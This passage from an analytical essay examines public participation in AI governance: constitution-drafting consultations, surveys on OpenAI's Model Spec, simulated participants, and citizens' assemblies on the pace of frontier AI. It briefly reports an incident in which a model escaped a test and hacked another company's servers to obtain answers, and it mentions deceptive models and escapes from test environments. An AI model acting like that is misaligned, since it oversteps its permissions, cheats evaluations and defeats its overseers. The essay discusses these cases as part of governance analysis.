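| All in the smaller cluster | 0.46 (fails) | 0.65 (fails) |
| Spread evenly across both | 0.52 (fails) | 0.73 (passes) |
| All in the larger cluster | 0.54 (fails) | 0.76 (passes) |

The same objectors can therefore block a popular principle if they are in the smaller cluster but not if they are in the larger one. They cannot choose their cluster, because the software assigns it based on all their votes. Disabled people might agree about accessibility but disagree about most other things, so they would be split between clusters. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their analysis cannot show whether any community lost out.

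The choice of voters also mattered. Two of the researchers' opening statements were that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should respect non-Western perspectives. Neither is among the 75 principles, although one principle is that the AI should be accepting of people of all races and religions. Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer societies. On this point, the company's staff gave more explicit attention to people abroad than the American voters did.

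### Consultations since 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that sought views on the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The survey included about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them had to read English, though they could explain their views in their own languages. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants ranked four possible answers to each.

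An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI had already trained this model on data related to human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

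OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to change. According to LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models could write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Despite substantial support among participants, it refused to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

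The refusal is easy to defend because participants ranked answers one prompt at a time, and a persuasive message may please the person who requests it while manipulating the people who receive it. Recipients are an affected community even if they never use the chatbot. But OpenAI decided what would protect them, and participants had no power to overrule it. The company also did not check its final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what they wanted.

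Anthropic relied more on experts for the constitution it published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges colleagues and external reviewers, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. The software developer Willison (2026) counted fifteen named outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic consulted specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Experts can spot confusions that a survey would miss, but consulting them does not replace consulting the public or the people most exposed to harm.

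Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One conversation about mentors' role in moral development led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, though Anthropic has not established how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. Anthropic, which decides what goes into the constitution, hopes that the talks "might inform" it.

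*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a written constitution helps the public understand and debate a model's values, whereas raters' individual choices are opaque. A list of 75 short principles does this better than the 2026 constitution, which Askell and colleagues wrote mainly for Claude and "optimized for precision over accessibility". Anthropic invited outside criticism, though the invitation does not oblige it to act on what it receives. In response, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, asked the company to anchor the constitution's undefined ethical terms in human rights law.

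Other researchers have collected preference data. The PRISM dataset contains the preferences of 1,500 English speakers, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains those of about 15,000 people in five countries. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that contributors to such datasets have no power over how developers finally configure a model.

### Too many uses for one community to foresee

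Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that participatory methods depend on a specific context, which general-purpose models lack. The same model may draft a tenant's complaint, explain a blood test and write computer code. People asked about a model in general can offer broad principles but cannot foresee most situations in which it might harm them.

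One proposal divides the work into layers. The general model is the foundation, and particular applications, such as a hospital's triage assistant, are the surface. A "subfloor" lies between them, where people in one field, such as medicine or journalism, develop technical resources, norms and forms of governance that many applications can share. Participants at this level can discuss situations they know without starting again for each product.

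Tests for health chatbots are one example of what the middle layer might contain. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a project in which community members and health specialists together create the categories for testing chatbots and judge the answers. Several developers could use the same test, and a hospital could refuse to buy a model that failed it.

Participation limited to one field gives people less control over the underlying model. Patients cannot easily fix a model that learned little of their language, and a company that sells to every industry may not change its training for just one. Some questions, such as how a model should treat private information, arise in almost every field. General consultations like Anthropic's remain useful for those questions, provided that developers don't treat broad agreement on a principle as agreement on how to apply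 it.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Consultation is slow and expensive, so some researchers have proposed using language models in place of human participants. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews these proposals, whose aims include cutting costs and making data more diverse. It argues that replacing people conflicts with the values behind involving them, namely representation, inclusion and understanding. Even a simulation that predicted every vote correctly would give nobody a say, and the simulated participants could not object if the developer ignored the result.

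The accuracy of such predictions depends on what the model knows about the person. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. This result is impressive, but the method requires interviewing each person before simulating them.

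Models simulate people less accurately when given only a demographic label. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared simulated answers with those of real people. The simulations often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than its members' own answers, and they understated the differences within groups. A developer who relied on them could mistake a stereotype for the group's own views. Simulated participants are safer for preparing a real consultation, such as by finding confusing questions beforehand.

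Developers may also use language models to summarise what real people have said, but the summaries can leave out some of their views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they considered their own view a minority one. Every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. OpenAI had a related problem when it turned its survey into proposed changes to the Spec. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want a model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method had missed this.

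## Whether participation can address catastrophic risks from frontier AI

The consultations described so far asked people how a chatbot should behave, but companies still decided whether to build more powerful models, and how fast. Those decisions matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Many researchers believe these systems carry catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction.

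In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, Lazar and Nelson argued that a narrow field was approaching the catastrophic risks of frontier AI in the wrong way. Large AI companies were then reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models. Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and claimed that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. Such an approach studies an AI system and its technical risks together with the institutions, incentives and power relations around it (Lazar, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*).

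A technical fix can limit some dangers by itself, so "only" is a strong word. The claim is more convincing for dangers that come from competition. For example, engineers might build a reliable off switch, but managers may not use it if they expect that doing so would lose them the market.

The Stanford workshop of November 2023, which Lazar helped to organise, explored what the approach would involve. Valenzuela and Harding report that Shalaleh Rismani presented a safety engineering method in which analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who controls each part of a system, and look for actions that could lead to those losses. The method assumes that the analysts already know which losses matter and have some control over the system. Outsiders could name losses the analysts had overlooked, but they could do little to give the analysts control.

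Researchers can study institutions without involving the public, however. An economist could analyse competition between AI companies without consulting anyone affected by it. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted interests was one attempt to show why the public should be involved. Marie-Therese Png offered another, arguing that power shapes what people count as a risk, so those without power should share in governing AI. She thought communities might need a say before they had access to the technology, but recognised that it was unclear who could speak for the many societies that have no influence.

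### Whose harms safety researchers study

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure how narrow the field is. They had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

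Part of this gap follows from how Silva and Oduro classified the papers. They gave each paper a single label and included discrimination in their definition of ethics, so most work on racial bias could not count as safety. They acknowledge that the split is "partly true by construction". Their measure of harm to people also excluded catastrophic risk on its own, so an abstract about preventing human extinction would have counted only if it named another harm.

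Two of the study's checks are less vulnerable to this problem. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their label, only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 per cent of the papers in the study. These results are good evidence that ethics and safety researchers work separately, but weaker evidence that safety researchers consider racism unimportant, because specialists in most fields leave other subjects to other specialists.

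Only 28 of the safety papers in the count were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which complicates the idea that safety research is preoccupied with catastrophe. Most were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave, which may bear on catastrophe indirectly. However, conference papers are an incomplete record of safety research. Shazeda Ahmed told the Stanford workshop that the AI Alignment Forum serves as a substitute for a journal.

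Company policies may matter more than papers because they determine when a developer has to act. Silva and Oduro note that developers wrote their frontier safety frameworks internally, without consulting communities. The frameworks set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Most have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

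Defenders of these priorities say that preventing extinction comes first because extinction would harm everyone. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, the physicist Max Tegmark answered that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the prospect of machines replacing humans as the apex intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Some people at the companies think the danger is near. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the odds of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

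The argument does not depend on odds that high, since even a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Silva and Oduro reply, following Ahmed, that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. That is a fair point about many large harms, but extinction is a catastrophe on any definition. A better reply is that the size of a danger does not settle who should decide what to do about it. If everyone could die, everyone belongs to an affected community, so Tegmark's premise is a reason to consult more widely.

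### A global assembly to set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, call for a global citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Its members would represent humanity's diversity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments. In an assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population, about 17 members would be Chinese and 4 American.

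In August, Landemore described in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* how a global assembly might form and what authority it could have. Local and national assemblies would feed into it, and the United Nations would be the natural convener. It could ratify, amend or replace a draft set of principles for AI. Courts could not enforce the result, but she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke and which states damage their reputations by ignoring.

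Landemore and Tang argue that a body without legal force could still be useful against a race between companies and between superpowers, because the race is a "stag hunt", a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each would rather share the stag, and settles for the hare only if he doubts the others. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead one side gains by racing on.

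The following hypothetical payoffs show how this works for two sides. Each number is the value to the side choosing between the rows.

| Choice | Other side slows down | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the other side slows down, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so slowing is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 75 per cent. Two sides that would both prefer to slow down may therefore both race because each is only 70 per cent sure that the other will slow down. Adding more sides makes this harder. If three rivals are each 90 per cent likely to slow down, independently of one another, the chance that all three do so is about 73 per cent, just below the 75 per cent threshold.

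Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness every side believes. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised independent evaluators continuing access to the company's systems, much like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same pledge. But evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies bring them in and write the risk thresholds they apply. An assembly of citizens chosen by lot, which neither side controls, could set the thresholds instead, making a report of compliance more believable. The assembly would still depend on evaluators with access to laboratories in both countries, because its members could not see for themselves whether a company had kept to a limit.

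Verification could also reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If inspectors caught cheating early enough for the other side to resume racing, and slowing alone was therefore worth 2 rather than 0, the required confidence would fall from 75 to 50 per cent.

None of this works if the payoff for racing alone is more than 4. Suppose it is 5. Racing then gives a side 5 instead of 4 if the other side slows down, and 3 instead of 0 if the other side races. Each side will therefore race even if it is certain that the other will not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust cannot solve it.

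Landemore and Tang deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that agrees with them about the danger has reason to see the race as a stag hunt, but one that thinks the danger is small and the lead would last will see a prisoner's dilemma. The proposal therefore depends on both governments' beliefs about AI risk as well as their trust in each other. An assembly could try to change those beliefs, but it would compete with each government's own advisers.

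The alternative is to make racing alone less rewarding. In the example, a penalty of 2 would reduce its payoff from 5 to 3 and restore the stag hunt. Landemore suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to preferential arrangements for chips and computing power. However, the United States, one of the two main racers, has much of the world's influence over chip supplies and is unlikely to use it against itself. Tang draws a comparison with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty set a binding date for ending the use of old refrigerants, which a witness could not do, and by Tang's account investors made managers switch only after that date was set.

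### Judging a risk that nobody has lived through

The claim that marginalised people recognise harm best is based on their experience of it, and nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. Smaller incidents offer some evidence, such as one Tang describes in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked into another AI company's servers to get the answers. But engineers, rather than members of a marginalised group, presumably understood that incident best.

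The case for public involvement in decisions about catastrophic risk therefore has to rest on people's right to a say in the risks others impose on them. Altman recently argued that some harm is acceptable in exchange for AI's benefits and for giving people agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. Engineers have no special authority over how much danger to accept, or in return for what, because that is a question of values.

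Austin cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. Some of the 63 per cent may have cared more about a data centre near their home than about extinction. An assembly could separate these motives better than a poll by asking members for their reasons.

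In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich doubts that new forms of participation are needed, because they overlap with existing institutions. He would rather make the public bodies that already govern more democratic. Catastrophic risk meets his test of coercion more easily than most uses of AI do, because nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. But meeting that test justifies democratic control in general, which a legislature could exercise. One advantage of a global assembly over a national legislature is that it can include people in Kenya or Brazil, who cannot vote out an American or Chinese government that endangers them.

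Most of the people who stand to lose from a catastrophe have not been born, so they cannot take part. Organisers could ask some members of an assembly to speak for them, but those members would be guessing at their wishes. Companies and governments would also have to guess, so this is no reason to prefer them to an assembly. People also disagree about how much weight future people deserve. *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, argues that the most influential approach to studying existential risk relies on a moral outlook that does not represent humanity's. If that is right, leaving the question to that field's experts would settle a moral disagreement in favour of one side. Participation might settle it in favour of the other if the public cared little about distant generations. The conflict is milder if the danger is as close as Hubinger thinks, because people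 alive today would then have ample reason to prevent extinction for their own sake.

### Technical, secret and urgent decisions

Most people do not know how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes training a council of 100 representative Americans, who would be briefed on AI for three months and then serve two-year terms. They would choose between constitutions for AI models but would not draft any. They would be better prepared than respondents to an ordinary survey, but experts in government and industry would compile the training material, so companies would help decide what their overseers learned. Critics of industry would need to help teach the council too.

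The task members are given matters as much as their training. Members who cannot interpret a safety test can still decide how large a chance of disaster would justify stopping a project. Experts would then judge whether a model exceeded that limit. The two jobs are hard to separate completely, because experts can disagree about the size of a risk, and the same limit is stricter in practice when their estimates are higher.

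Dividing the work in this way also helps keep dangerous information secret. An assembly can limit how much help AI models may give with biological weapons without learning how to make them. It would then have to trust whoever inspected the models, so it would be safer if the assembly had a say in choosing the inspectors and the companies did not.

An emergency may leave no time to convene citizens. According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, they could agree in advance on limits to what officials may do, and later review whether the officials acted legitimately. For example, an assembly might authorise a regulator to halt a training run for 30 days if a model escaped its test environment. In an emergency that nobody had foreseen, citizens could only review the officials' actions afterwards.

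To address urgency, Landemore proposes consulting people in three stages, starting with the quickest. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI could each ask a large share of their roughly one billion users what AI should and should never do, and language models could turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Slower local, national and global assemblies would follow if time allowed.

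She concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since users of these products are not a representative sample of humanity. The companies whose pace is in question would also own the systems used for the consultation. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. A draft that passed through such models could misstate what people said, and the later stages that might correct it are the most likely to run out of time.

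### Deliberations held so far

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and held a roundtable on the risks of AI. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs before the project's report was finished, Tang said that people did not want OpenAI to adjust its models opaquely for everyone, and wanted it to be more accountable to its users. This finding concerns who should control the technology and gives little guidance on how much catastrophic risk the public would accept.

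Taiwan has gone further, though on a smaller danger. In 2024, when scammers were using deepfakes in online advertisements, Tang's ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do. As Tang describes it, the organisers chose 447 respondents to match the wider population and seated them at tables of ten. Members had to persuade the others at their table before an idea could go forward. A language model combined the proposals from 44 rooms into a single package. Tang reports that 85 per cent of the assembly agreed with it and the rest said they could live with it. Several parties in the legislature then supported it, and within a year impersonation advertisements had fallen by 94 per cent.

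This is an impressive record for a public deliberation on AI, because discussion led to law and the result could be measured. However, Tang ran the ministry responsible, and the figures do not show how many advertisements would have disappeared without the assembly. The problem was also easier than frontier AI because victims could recognise the harm, a national legislature could act on it, and officials could count the advertisements before and after. A successful effort to prevent extinction would produce no comparable figures.

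International efforts are at an earlier stage. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups, which suggests that deliberation across borders is practical. In July 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, published a white paper and issued recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI. By September it was designing a toolkit for community assemblies. This work is preparatory, and no government or company has yet committed to following what such assemblies decide.

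### Random samples and the people harmed most

A random sample of the public may include very few people from the groups at greatest risk. A minority that made up 1 per cent of Taiwan's population would have had about four members in the assembly of 447, leaving at least 40 of the 44 tables with none. Because ideas needed a table's support to go further, a concern known only to that minority would have had little chance of reaching the final package.

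Taiwan now appears to use a different method too. Tang says that for each category of AI risk, the ministry convenes the people harmed by such systems, and together they set the terms on which those systems may enter the country. Organisers could combine the methods by having affected groups present evidence to a randomly chosen assembly, or by reserving seats for them in the assembly. Reserved seats would again raise Táíwò's problem of who gets to speak for a group.

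A random sample is a reasonable way to represent the people at risk of extinction, because the whole public shares the danger. Preventing it would burden some people more than others. For instance, patients who hope that AI will speed up research into a rare disease could lose a great deal from a slowdown, and an assembly of 100 people might not include any of them.
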